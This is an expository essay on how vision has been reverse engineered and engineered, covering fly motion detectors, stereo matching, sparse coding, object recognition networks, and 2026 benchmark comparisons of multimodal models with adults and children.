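For decades researchers could test the detector only by its output, without knowing which cells did the multiplying. In the fruit fly, the first cells that respond to direction are T4 cells, for moving bright edges, and T5 cells, for moving dark ones. Each has four kinds, for motion up, down, left and right. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* recounts how electron microscopy of a small piece of the fly's brain showed that different cell types contact T4 and T5 at different places along their branches. A direction detector needs this kind of asymmetric wiring, and the finding led to a decade of experiments on how the cells use it.

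The detector turned out to have three inputs instead of two. Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016), in *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, used a telescope to shine light on single points of the fly's visual grid while recording from T4 cells that prefer upward motion. When they lit three neighbouring points in upward order, the cell's response was larger than the sum of its responses to each point alone, and in downward order it was smaller. Hassenstein and Reichardt had proposed the amplification seen in upward order, and Horace Barlow and William Levick had proposed the suppression seen in downward order for the rabbit's retina in the 1960s. The two effects occur on opposite sides of the area the cell monitors.

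Simulations by Haag and colleagues suggested why a fly would have both mechanisms. A model cell with only one responded to the wrong direction almost as strongly as to the right one, while a cell with both hardly responded to the wrong direction at all. But this difference largely disappeared once they subtracted the output of cells that preferred the opposite direction, as the fly's large pooling cells do with the help of inhibitory neurons. The 1950s model therefore describes the final output well even though it was wrong about the circuit's parts, and experiments on behaviour or on the large cells could hardly have revealed the mistake.

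The multiplication also has a physical explanation. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, found that in darkness, Mi9 neurons constantly release glutamate onto the T4 cell. The glutamate opens channels in the cell's membrane, and the resulting leak cancels most of any excitation. When a bright edge arrives from the preferred direction, it reaches Mi9 first and silences it. The channels close, and the cell's electrical resistance rises to about 147% of its initial value. Then the edge reaches the neurons that excite the cell. Because voltage is current multiplied by resistance, the same current now changes the cell's voltage more.

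Groschner and colleagues tested this by switching off the gene for the channel. Normal T4 cells responded to motion 60° away from their preferred direction at 73% of their maximum. Cells without the channel responded at 90%, so they were less selective. The altered flies also turned too much in response to moving bright edges, but not to dark ones.

Researchers still disagree about how much amplification there is. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* (Haag, Mishra and Borst, 2017) reports both amplification and suppression in all four kinds of T4 and T5. *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* (Gruntman, Romani and Reiser, 2019) reports only suppression in T5. The first study measured calcium and the second measured voltage. Calcium doesn't rise in proportion to voltage, which could account for some of the disagreement.

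### A network with a fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used the wiring diagram to build a working model of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The diagram gave the number of contacts between each pair of cells, but not how strong a contact was or how fast a cell reacted. The researchers assumed that cells of the same type were alike, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by gradient descent, training the network to estimate the motion at every point in video sequences, without using any recordings of neural activity.

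They trained 50 such networks from different starting points and compared the ten that performed best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion and that the cells feeding them do not. In the trained networks, T4 combined fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring point, as in real flies. Some predictions were wrong. For example, Tm4, which feeds T5, responded to light in the wrong direction in the networks. The networks also predicted something new, that cells called TmY3 may detect motion through a separate pathway.

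Networks with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers got most preferences for light or dark right but predicted direction poorly. Even training did not always produce the fly's solution. The 50 trained networks fell into three groups, based on the T4 cells that should prefer upward motion. These cells preferred upward motion in one group (average task error 5.297), preferred downward motion in another (5.316) and had no preference in the third (5.357). The correct group did best, but by so little that performance alone would be a weak reason to trust it. In the downward group, two of the input types had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Lappalainen and colleagues pointed out that measuring one cell type in a real fly would therefore show what the others do.

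This model combines copying with search. Its builders knew from decades of earlier work what to train it on and which cells to check, but they did not work out how a fly should detect motion.

The origin of the delay is uncertain. Borst (2025), in *Differential temporal filtering in the fly optic lobe*, simulated 65 cell types in five neighbouring columns of the fly's visual system and adjusted the model to match recordings from 13 of those cell types. The model fitted best when some of the first cells after the receptors had a current that switches on when their voltage drops and pushes it back up. Borst predicted that removing this current in flies would strongly affect motion detection. The simulation makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. A version fitted without the current still reproduced most of the brief responses, through feedback between cells, and missed the data by only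 about 7%.

Engineers have built Hassenstein-Reichardt detectors into low-power chips and small robots, but most computer vision programs have measured motion in other ways. One standard method divides the change in brightness over time by the change across space. If the image gets brighter by 2 units per degree from left to right, and a fixed point gets darker by 20 units per second, the pattern is moving right at 10° per second. This method gives the speed directly, whatever the pattern, but the division magnifies noise wherever the image is nearly uniform. In 1994 the physicists Marc Potters and William Bialek showed mathematically that the best possible estimator resembles the fly's method when the signal is noisy and the engineers' method when it is clear. Both methods may therefore suit their uses, since an insect's tiny lenses provide a noisier signal than a good camera does.

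### Depth from two images

Each eye sees the world from a slightly different position, so nearby things shift more between the two images than distant ones. Simple geometry converts a shift into a distance, but it is hard to find which point in one image corresponds to which point in the other.

Around 1960, Béla Julesz, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, showed that the brain can compare the two eyes' images without first recognising objects in each, which many people had assumed it needed to do. He had a computer fill a square with random black and white dots and make a copy. In the copy, he shifted a smaller square in the middle sideways by a few dots and filled the gap with new random dots. Each picture on its own looks like noise. But when one eye sees the first picture and the other eye sees the second, most people see a square floating in front of the background or behind it, so the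 brain must have compared the pictures before recognising the square.

Julesz's stereograms isolated the problem but also showed how ambiguous it is, since a black dot in one picture could match any of many black dots in the other. In 1976 Marr and Poggio narrowed the possible matches using facts about the physical world. A point on a surface looks about the same to both eyes, so black dots should match only black dots. A point is in only one place at a time, so each dot should have at most one match (uniqueness). Matter forms mostly smooth surfaces, so neighbouring dots should usually have similar shifts (continuity).

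Their algorithm turns these constraints into a network. There is one unit for every possible match, that is, for every position $(x, y)$ and shift $d$. A unit starts at 1 if the two dots have the same colour and at 0 otherwise. All units then update repeatedly by the rule

$$C_{xyd}^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{neighbours}} C \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_{\text{rivals}} C \;+\; C_{xyd}^{\text{start}}\Big).$$

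The neighbours are nearby units with the same shift, and they implement continuity. The rivals are units that match one of the same two dots to a different dot, and they implement uniqueness. $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the rivals inhibit the unit, and $\sigma$ outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A single row of dots is enough to see it work. Let 1 be black and 0 white, and suppose the two eyes see

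- left: 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0
- right: 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0

The first four dots are in the same place in both rows. The last four have moved one place to the right, and a new white dot fills the gap. A program that doesn't know this finds eleven possible matches with a shift of 0 or 1, three of which are false. In a simplified version of the rule, each possible match gets one point for every other match with the same shift among the two nearest positions on either side, and loses one for each rival:

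| Left dot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 0 | – | −1 |
| Shift 1 | – | −2 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Dot 6, for example, is black in both rows, so it could have a shift of 0. Dots 4 and 8 support this match. But left dot 6 could also match right dot 7, and right dot 6 could also match left dot 5. These two rival matches cancel the support, so the total is 0. If the program keeps only positive scores, the first four dots get a shift of 0 and the last four a shift of 1, which is correct. Longer rows contain more accidental matches and need several rounds. A two-dimensional picture helps because neighbours above and below also count.

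Marr and Poggio's program solved Julesz's stereograms. They had derived its constraints by thinking about surfaces, not by recording from neurons, so this is a purer case of design than the motion detector, although the stereograms came from research on human perception. But experiments on people ruled out the algorithm as the brain's method, and later recordings from monkeys supported that conclusion. In 1997 Bruce Cumming and Andrew Parker showed monkeys stereograms in which every black dot in one eye's picture corresponded to a white dot in the other's. People see no clear depth in such pictures, and under Marr and Poggio's rule none of the true pairs could match. Many cells in the first visual area of the monkeys' cortex responded anyway, often with their preferences reversed. These cells seem to compare small patches of the two images without deciding which dots belong together, so later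 areas must make that decision.

The idea behind the algorithm lasted longer than the algorithm itself. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe it, with hindsight, as minimising the sum of two costs:

$$E = \text{mismatch between the matched points} + \text{roughness of the shifts}.$$

If the probability of a solution is proportional to $e^{-E}$, the solution with the lowest $E$ is also the most probable. The first term of $E$ then measures how well a scene explains the images, and the second measures how likely such a scene was to begin with. Semi-global matching, a method from 2005 that engineers still use in mapping and robotics, minimises a function of this kind. It adds a small penalty where the shift changes by one step and a larger one where it jumps, so a scene can have edges. Many newer systems learn to match from examples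 instead.

### Describing images with few active cells

A third line of work started from a theory of communication. Around 1960 Horace Barlow, the physiologist who later worked on the rabbit's retina, proposed that early vision removes redundancy. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so sending every value in full wastes the limited capacity of nerve fibres. If four neighbouring values are 100, 101, 103 and 102, a cell could send the first and then only the differences, +1, +2 and −1. Barlow took the mathematics from engineering, where Claude Shannon had developed it for telephone and telegraph systems.

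This efficient coding hypothesis predicts how a cell should respond to different contrasts. Suppose a cell can send ten distinguishable levels of response. If it uses all ten equally often, each response carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information. If it uses one level 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, a response carries only 0.72 bits on average. To use all its levels equally often, the cell should be most sensitive to the contrasts that occur most often, and its response to a given contrast should be proportional to the fraction of contrasts in its surroundings that are lower. In 1981 the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes and calculated the predicted response curve from those measurements alone. The curve closely matched recordings from the cells that receive signals from a blowfly's light receptors.

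Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a related idea to the mammalian cortex in 1996. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had discovered decades earlier that many cells in the first visual area respond to a line or edge at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field asked whether a good code for natural images would need such cells. They described each small patch of an image, $I$, as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a number $a_i$ that represents how active one cell is. They then looked for the patterns and numbers that minimise

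$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \beta \sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty for activity, for example $S(a) = |a|$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This penalty makes the code sparse, meaning that only a few cells are active for any one image. Suppose one set of patterns reproduces an edge with activities 1 and 0, and another reproduces it equally well with activities 0.71 and 0.71. The squares of the activities add up to 1 for both sets, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 1.42 for the second, so the first is better.

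The program started with random patterns. For each patch, it found the activities that minimized the combined reconstruction error and sparseness penalty, then adjusted the patterns by gradient descent. It also kept the patterns' values from growing, because larger values would have let it shrink the activities without making the code sparser. After many patches from photographs of natural scenes, most of the patterns became short stripes, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the stripes that Hubel and Wiesel's cells preferred. A standard method that finds the best small set of patterns for reconstructing images, without a sparseness penalty, instead produces waves that spread over the whole patch.

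People chose the quantity to minimise for a reason they could state, then used a search to find the striped patterns. The result was still easy to understand, because edges are common in natural scenes and one well-placed stripe can describe an edge that would otherwise take many numbers to describe.

The match with biology is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers already knew about the cells, and they have since obtained similar stripes by minimising other quantities, such as the statistical dependence between the cells' responses. The cortex may well use a sparse code, but the stripes alone can't show that it minimises this quantity. Engineers widely use sparsity to remove noise from photographs and reconstruct medical scans from fewer measurements. JPEG compression also works because most of the numbers that describe a block of pixels are close to zero, although its designers used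 fixed waves rather than learned stripes.

### Whether Marr specified the wrong problem

All three algorithms depend on someone having correctly stated what vision is for. Marr thought that human vision produces a true description of the shapes, positions and colours of things. Hoffman and Singh, in *Computational Evolutionary Perception*, objected that natural selection rewards only perceptions that help an organism survive and reproduce, and these need not be true. If they are right, anyone who reverse engineers human vision by asking how it recovers the truth is studying a problem that evolution never solved.

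They illustrated this with an animal that has to choose between territories, each containing 0 to 100 units of some resource. The animal does best with 25 or 75 units and worst with 0, 50 or 100, and it can see only four colours. Suppose it sees the amount of resource as accurately as four colours allow, with red for 0 to 25 units, yellow for 25 to 50, blue for 50 to 75 and green for 75 to 100. Because the payoff rises and falls symmetrically, every colour has the same average payoff. If it has to choose between a poor territory with 48 units and a good one with 71, it sees yellow and blue, and can only guess. A rival that sees green where the payoff is high and red where it is low will choose correctly, but it can't tell 0 units from 50 or 100, since all three look red.

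Marr had accepted a version of this for simpler animals. He thought a housefly has no real idea of a surface and computes only a few quantities that help it land or chase a mate. The motion detector supports this view, because its output mixes speed with the width of the stripes but is still good enough for steering. Hoffman and Singh asked why people should be different. They reported simulations in which perceptions tuned to payoffs beat truthful ones in a variety of worlds, but considered the general question open.

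*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* makes the argument mathematical. It counts all the ways of assigning payoffs to states of the world and shows that almost none preserve the world's structure, such as the order from less to more. For example, ten different payoffs can be assigned to ten amounts of food in about 3.6 million ways, and only one makes every larger amount better. The weakness is that the count treats all assignments as equally likely. The paper defends this as the only unbiased choice and says anyone who prefers another must justify it. There seems to be a fairly good justification, because payoffs come from physics and biology. A cliff edge one metre away is usually about as dangerous as one slightly further off, but a random assignment would make these two dangers unrelated.

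Some critics also point to cases where truth is plainly useful. *Objects of consciousness* records the objection that seeing the truth helps you survive when a tiger is charging at you. The example is less decisive than it sounds, because an animal that simply felt an urge to run would survive too.

A better reply is that animals use the same perceptions for many purposes. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, pointed out that a person may want a stick first for a fire and then for self-defence, but the stick doesn't look different when the goal changes. In their evolutionary simulations, perceptions tuned to payoffs and truthful perceptions became harder to tell apart as the number of independent goals increased. If the animal in Hoffman and Singh's example sometimes also needed as much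 of the resource as possible, seeing 0 and 100 units as the same red would leave it unable to tell the worst amount from the best. Each new goal gives it a reason to distinguish amounts that it could previously treat alike, and with enough goals it has to distinguish nearly all of them.

This reply works well for properties such as distance, size and shape, which matter for almost everything a person does, but less well for an animal with a few fixed habits. Marr made roughly the same distinction. The reply also doesn't address one part of the objection, Hoffman and Singh's suggestion that even objects and surfaces might be the wrong terms for describing reality. A simulation can't test this if its programmers have already decided what its world contains.

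That deeper doubt matters little to an engineer, who can decide what a machine should measure and check the result. A stereo camera that correctly reports the distance to a wall has succeeded whether or not human vision evolved to do the same. A machine also doesn't always need a full description of the scene. Yuille and Kersten note that driving a car or playing baseball requires only the information relevant to the task, although they think people can recover a rough model of the whole scene when they need one. The doubt matters more for reverse engineering. Someone who assumed that a fly's motion cells measure speed would treat the cells' dependence on stripe width as a defect to explain, even though the fly may never have needed an accurate speed.

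## Object recognition: hand-written features and learned ones

Marr and Poggio could match the images from two eyes using a few facts about surfaces, because those facts hold for every kind of surface. Nobody has found a comparable list of facts about chairs. A chair can have four legs, one or none, and the image of a particular chair changes with the viewpoint, the light and whatever is in front of it. People tried for decades to write programs that recognise everyday objects, but the programs that now do it well learned nearly all their features from examples. A feature is a quantity that a program computes from part of an image, such as how sharply the brightness changes from left to right.

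### From a summer project to SIFT

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, proposed in a memo that the laboratory's summer workers build a significant part of a visual system. They would first write programs to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and chaos. Later programs would name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. Papert planned to start with balls, bricks and cylinders and move on to things like tools and cups. He chose the task partly because people could work on separate pieces of it.

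The pieces turned out to depend on one another. If a white cup stands in front of a white wall, brightness alone may not show the cup's edge, and a program needs a rough description of what cups look like to find it. The summer workers did not solve the problem, and programs kept failing to recognize everyday objects in ordinary photographs for more than forty years.

Many researchers simplified the pictures instead. Yuille and Kersten describe programs that built objects out of simple volumes such as cylinders, or that rotated a stored three-dimensional model until it lined up with the edges in a drawing. Photographs have broken edges, shadows and clutter. Yuille and Liu (2018) recalled in *Deep Nets* that researchers discovered in the 1980s that methods developed on artificial images usually needed enormous changes to work on realistic ones, if they could be made to work at all. Direct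 design did better in scenes with only a few kinds of thing. Ernst Dickmanns and his collaborators in Germany built cars that drove 1,000 kilometres on the autobahn by detecting the edges of lanes and other vehicles and using control theory to steer.

David Lowe, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, made progress on recognizing objects in photographs by looking for small patches instead of whole objects. His scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which he published in 1999 and refined in 2004, picks out patches that a program can find again in another picture of the same object.

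It begins by blurring the image by different amounts and subtracting neighbouring versions:

$$D(x,y,\sigma) = L(x,y,k\sigma) - L(x,y,\sigma).$$

$L(x,y,\sigma)$ is the brightness at position $(x,y)$ after blurring over a width $\sigma$, and $k$ is a fixed number slightly larger than 1. A spot produces the strongest difference when the blur fits its size. The program compares each point with 26 neighbours (eight at the same blur, nine at the next finer blur and nine at the next coarser one) and keeps it if its value is higher than all of theirs or lower than all of theirs. If the camera moves closer and the spot doubles in size, the peak moves to a blur twice as wide, so the program selects the same patch of the object. It discards faint points, and it discards points along a straight edge because their position along the edge is uncertain.

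The program then gives each patch a direction. It measures the gradient (the direction in which brightness rises fastest) at every pixel and takes the most common direction in the patch as zero. Suppose the most common direction is 40° and another part of the patch has a gradient at 70°. If the camera turns by 25°, these become 65° and 95°, but the difference is still 30°.

Finally, the program divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of squares and adds up the strength of the gradients in eight directions within each square, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. It then scales this list, treated as a vector, to length 1. Brightening the whole picture by a fixed amount does not change the gradients. Doubling the contrast doubles every number, but the scaling cancels this, just as (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Small distortions make little difference because each square records how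 much gradient it contains but not exactly where. Lowe took this last idea from a model of cells in the visual cortex, so SIFT is partly a product of reverse engineering.

To recognise an object, the program compares a patch in the new picture with the stored patches and picks the one with the closest numbers. Lowe accepted a match only if its distance was less than 0.8 times the distance to the second-closest patch. In his tests this removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. Three matches that agreed on an object's position, size and angle were enough to suggest that it was there, even if something hid most of it.

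Lowe could give a reason for every step, so SIFT easily meets the explanation standard. But it recognises a particular mug rather than mugs in general, since two mugs may have no patch in common. To recognise categories, researchers grouped similar patches into a vocabulary, counted how often each group occurred in a picture and trained a classifier on the counts. Others built deformable part models, in which a learned template for each part of an object can shift, but shifting lowers the match score. The face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001 used about 6,000 simple light-and-dark patterns that a learning algorithm had picked from some 160,000. By 2010, the leading "hand-written" systems also relied on learning, in that people wrote the features and an algorithm learned which combinations of them indicated a dog.

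### What convolutional networks borrowed from the cat

Neural networks for vision draw more directly on biology. Hubel and Wiesel called the edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex of cats simple cells. They also found complex cells there, which respond best to a particular angle too, but do so anywhere within a small region. They proposed that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different positions.

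In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a network, the neocognitron. One layer detects small patterns, using the same weights at every position. The next layer pools the results, so that a unit responds if the pattern appears anywhere nearby. Further pairs of layers do the same with larger patterns. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness values 3 3 3 9 9 9, a filter that subtracts each value from the one to its right outputs 0 0 6 0 0. If the edge moves one place to the right, the output is 0 0 0 6 0. A pooling unit that takes the largest value gives 6 in both cases, so it detects the edge regardless of its exact position.

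Fukushima's network learned without labels, by strengthening the connections of the cells that responded most to a pattern. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories kept the repeated filters but set the weights by gradient descent on labelled examples, creating the convolutional network. Because the filters repeated across the image, the network's 64,660 connections shared only 9,760 adjustable numbers. They trained it on 7,291 handwritten digits from American envelopes, and it misread 5% of 2,007 new ones.

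Local filters, pooling and the arrangement in layers came from biology, and the patterns that the filters detect were learned in training. In 2009, Kevin Jarrett, LeCun and colleagues measured how much each contributed. They gave a network two stages of filters with random values that never changed, and trained only the classifier on top. With suitable pooling, this network correctly named almost 63% of the pictures in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. Learned filters raised the figure to just over 65%. The structure borrowed from biology therefore accounted for most of the accuracy on that dataset, although the learning algorithm had only 30 training pictures per category to learn from.

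With enough pictures, much of the borrowed structure becomes unnecessary. The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cuts an image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on 1.3 million pictures but better after training on 300 million, which is consistent with Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". According to Yuille and Kersten, transformers have increasingly replaced convolutional networks for most vision tasks, though the two are sometimes combined.

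### The 2012 ImageNet result

Until 2012 most computer vision researchers had little faith in neural networks. Their doubt was partly justified, because deformable part models did better on the small datasets of the time. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began to publish in 2009, let researchers compare methods on a much larger collection of images. Its annual contest provided 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A system could make five guesses for each test photograph and scored an error if none was right.

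In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the winning entry, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, averaged the predictions of several convolutional networks and had an error rate of 15.3%. The best system with hand-written features, from a team at the University of Tokyo, combined SIFT with several other descriptors and had an error rate of 26.2%. Two of the Toronto networks had also trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Without these two, the error rate was 16.4%, so the extra data accounts for only about one of the eleven percentage points between the teams.

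Krizhevsky's network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics chips. During training, many of the filters in its first layer became stripes at various angles, which nobody had specified. People chose the number of layers, a simple function that sped up training, and a method of switching off units at random so that the network relied less on any one of them. Yuille and Liu point out that researchers had developed almost all the basic ideas by the 1990s, but nobody appreciated their strength until large datasets and fast chips arrived.

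The networks' error rates fell to 3.6% by 2015. Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, had practised on 500 of the photographs in 2014 and then labelled 1,500 others with an error rate of 5.1%. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong. The networks had met the performance standard for sorting photographs into these 1,000 categories, and newspapers reported that machines had beaten people. But the contest includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a person who can't name them all may still see every dog clearly.

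### How far stated principles can replace training

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat has given defenders of design some of their best evidence. His scattering networks have the layers of a convolutional network, but he derived the filters from mathematics instead of learning them. A useful description of an image should hardly change when an object shifts or bends slightly. Averaging over a region removes the effect of shifts, but loses too much. The rows 1 −1 1 −1 and 0 0 0 0, for instance, both average to zero. Mallat therefore takes absolute values before averaging, which gives 1 for the first row and 0 for the second. For an image $x$, wavelets $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ (short waves of a chosen width and angle) and an averaging filter $\phi$, the outputs of the first two layers are

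$$|x * \psi_1| * \phi \quad\text{and}\quad \big|\,|x * \psi_1| * \psi_2\,\big| * \phi,$$

where $*$ means applying a filter at every position. The second layer recovers some of the detail that averaging destroyed in the first. Mallat proved that if an image bends slightly, the output changes by at most an amount proportional to the bending. Nobody has a comparably useful guarantee for an ordinary trained network.

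On handwritten digits, Joan Bruna and Mallat reported an error rate of 0.43% in 2013, slightly better than the 0.53% of a good trained network. Photographs were harder. In 2015 Edouard Oyallon and Mallat reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, when the best trained networks reached about 92%. Mallat's group narrowed the gap by adding learned parts to fixed scattering layers. Their 2020 network, which added one learned table of patterns and a trained classifier, beat AlexNet on ImageNet. A year later, with learned mixing between the layers, they matched ResNet-18, a small trained network from 2015. It seems that people can design features that account for shifting and bending, but the differences between similar categories, such as spaniels and setters, still have to be learned from pictures.

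CRATE, which Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies design to the transformer. They began with an objective for $Z$, the list of vectors that represents the patches of an image:

$$\text{maximise}\quad R(Z) - R_c(Z) - \lambda\,\lVert Z\rVert_0.$$

$R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to describe all the vectors together. $R_c(Z)$ is the number needed if the description can use the fact that each vector belongs to one of several simple groups. The difference is large when the groups are far apart but each one is compact. The last term counts the nonzero entries, so it favours sparse descriptions like those that Olshausen and Field looked for. Each layer of CRATE takes one approximate step towards more compact groups and another towards sparseness. The formula that Yu and colleagues derived for the first step closely resembled attention, which earlier engineers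 had adopted largely because it worked.

CRATE, with 23 million weights, classified 70.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly on its first guess, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer with 22 million. A larger version from 2024 reached 85.1% after additional training on a bigger set of pictures. Google's original large vision transformer had reached 85.2% with the same bigger set, although the details of training differed. A design that starts from a stated goal therefore loses little accuracy, at least on this test.

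Yu and colleagues called such networks "white-box", a name that fits the form of the layers better than their contents. The objective explains why a layer has an attention step, but gradient descent still sets the millions of weights that define the groups, and people have to examine the trained network to find out what the groups are. It is also unclear how much the objective explains. In 2024 Yunzhe Hu, Difan Zou and Dong Xu noted that the original work had not settled whether trained networks optimise it. They compared many variants and found that networks that scored better on the objective also tended to do better on new pictures. This correlation is encouraging, but it is weaker support than a derivation would be.

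### Whether trained networks found evolution's solution

If a network trained only to name objects ended up working like the visual cortex, the search that trained it would have found evolution's solution again without anyone copying it. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues published the first strong evidence for this in 2014. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images of 64 objects. They also showed the images to a network trained to categorise objects but never fitted to neural data. For each site, they found the weighted sum of the network's top-layer units that best matched the responses to some of the images, then tested it on the rest.

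The sums predicted 48.5% of the non-noise variation in IT responses. The network's middle layer best matched V4, an earlier visual area. Across thousands of candidate networks, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. Training networks to categorise objects seemed to make them do it more like the brain does.

In 2018 Martin Schrimpf, DiCarlo and colleagues found that this trend faded once networks classified about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. In 2023 Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported from three independent experiments that networks had become worse at predicting IT as their ImageNet accuracy rose. They also used recordings that show which parts of a picture drive the cells' activity. The most accurate networks relied on different parts, and the mismatch grew with accuracy. A year earlier, the same group had compared the parts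 of a picture that 84 networks used with those that people considered informative, and found a similar trade-off.

When Linsley and colleagues penalised networks during training for relying on parts of a picture that people ignore, the networks' accuracy and their prediction of neural activity improved together. They did not conclude that networks are the wrong kind of model. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found that neural prediction levelled off rather than declined as networks grew, while the match with people's behaviour kept improving. This suggests that some of the reported decline comes from differences in how companies and laboratories trained their networks.

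A more basic objection is that predicting a cell's response doesn't identify the procedure that produces it. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Convolutional networks and transformers, which process images quite differently, predicted the scans about equally well when other factors were the same. The choice of training pictures affected accuracy more. If two different procedures match the brain equally well, the match can't show which one the brain uses, if either. Yuille and Liu called neural prediction a starting point. They noted that the cortex has many connections from later areas back to earlier ones, which standard networks lack, and that monkeys' visual systems also have to estimate depth and three-dimensional shape.

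Behavioural experiments can distinguish some ways of recognising objects. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard trained network, chose it 22% of the time. It had learned to recognise cats largely by their fur, which works on ordinary photographs. After training on pictures with scrambled textures, the same type of network chose the shape 81% of the time, and a Google network with 22 billion weights reached 87% in 2023. Networks can evidently come close to human behaviour on this test, but learning to name photographs correctly is not enough to make them match it.

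### Altered images and unfamiliar viewpoints

A network that relies on texture or background can fail when these change. Yuille and Liu described an object detector tested on a sofa in a computer-generated room. From one side, with the camera raised by 30°, the detector scored a perfect 1.0. When the camera was raised to 60° on the same side, it scored 0.1. The training pictures probably included few sofas seen from above. In an older dataset, programs found fish easily because only fish had water behind them. Datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain a baby sitting in the road, so a good average score is little evidence of how a car's detector would handle one.

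Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can also make a network give the wrong answer. Yuille and Kersten attribute both problems to datasets that are too small to represent the complexity of natural images. They are encouraged by systems such as Segment Anything, which outlines objects and learned from an enormous collection of images that networks labelled and people corrected. They think such systems suggest that, for some visual tasks, a network trained on more than a critical amount of data works on almost all real photographs.

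In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and images with noise or blur. The best networks, some of which had learned from up to a billion images, beat people on most of the sets. But the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and the networks still got different pictures wrong than people did. The best networks had caught up with people on many of the distortions researchers had thought to test, but they had not become robust in the way people are.

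### Machine vision against adults and children in 2026

By 2026 the leading systems were language models that also accept images, and people used them for much more than naming objects. In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested these models on abilities that children develop early. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then collected 388 questions that require little language or knowledge. A model might have to follow a tangled line to its end, find the piece that fits a gap, or count the blocks in a stack, including hidden ones. Two experts checked every answer.

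Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, scored 94.1% on average. In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. It counted stacked blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, while the adults made no mistakes. When the task was to find two identical figures among similar ones, no model scored above 26.5%, and the adults scored 80%.

The comparison with children is less exact. The children all came from one school, with 20 in each of four age groups from 3 to 12, and they answered 20 questions during a single class period. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

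Chen and colleagues attributed the models' poor results to the way they turn pictures into words. When asked which bin a tangled line led to, Gemini described the route step by step and switched to another line at a crossing, whereas a person just follows the line. But turning pictures into words can't be the whole explanation, because image generators, which can draw their answers, also did badly. On a related set of 280 questions, the best of three generators, Nano Banana Pro, drew 18.3% of the solutions correctly and failed on every maze. Larger models scored only a little higher. Within the Qwen3-VL family, a model with 4 billion weights scored 14.6% and one with 235 billion scored 22.2%.

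Six months later the numbers looked very different. In July 2026 Kimi (2026), the site on which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presents its models, published BabyVision scores for models that could also write and run Python programs:

| Tested | Reported | Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | January 2026 | picture and question | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | picture and question | 49.7 |
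| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | picture and question | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | picture and question | 14.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | with Python | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | with Python | 88.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | with Python | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | with Python | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | with Python | 81.2 |

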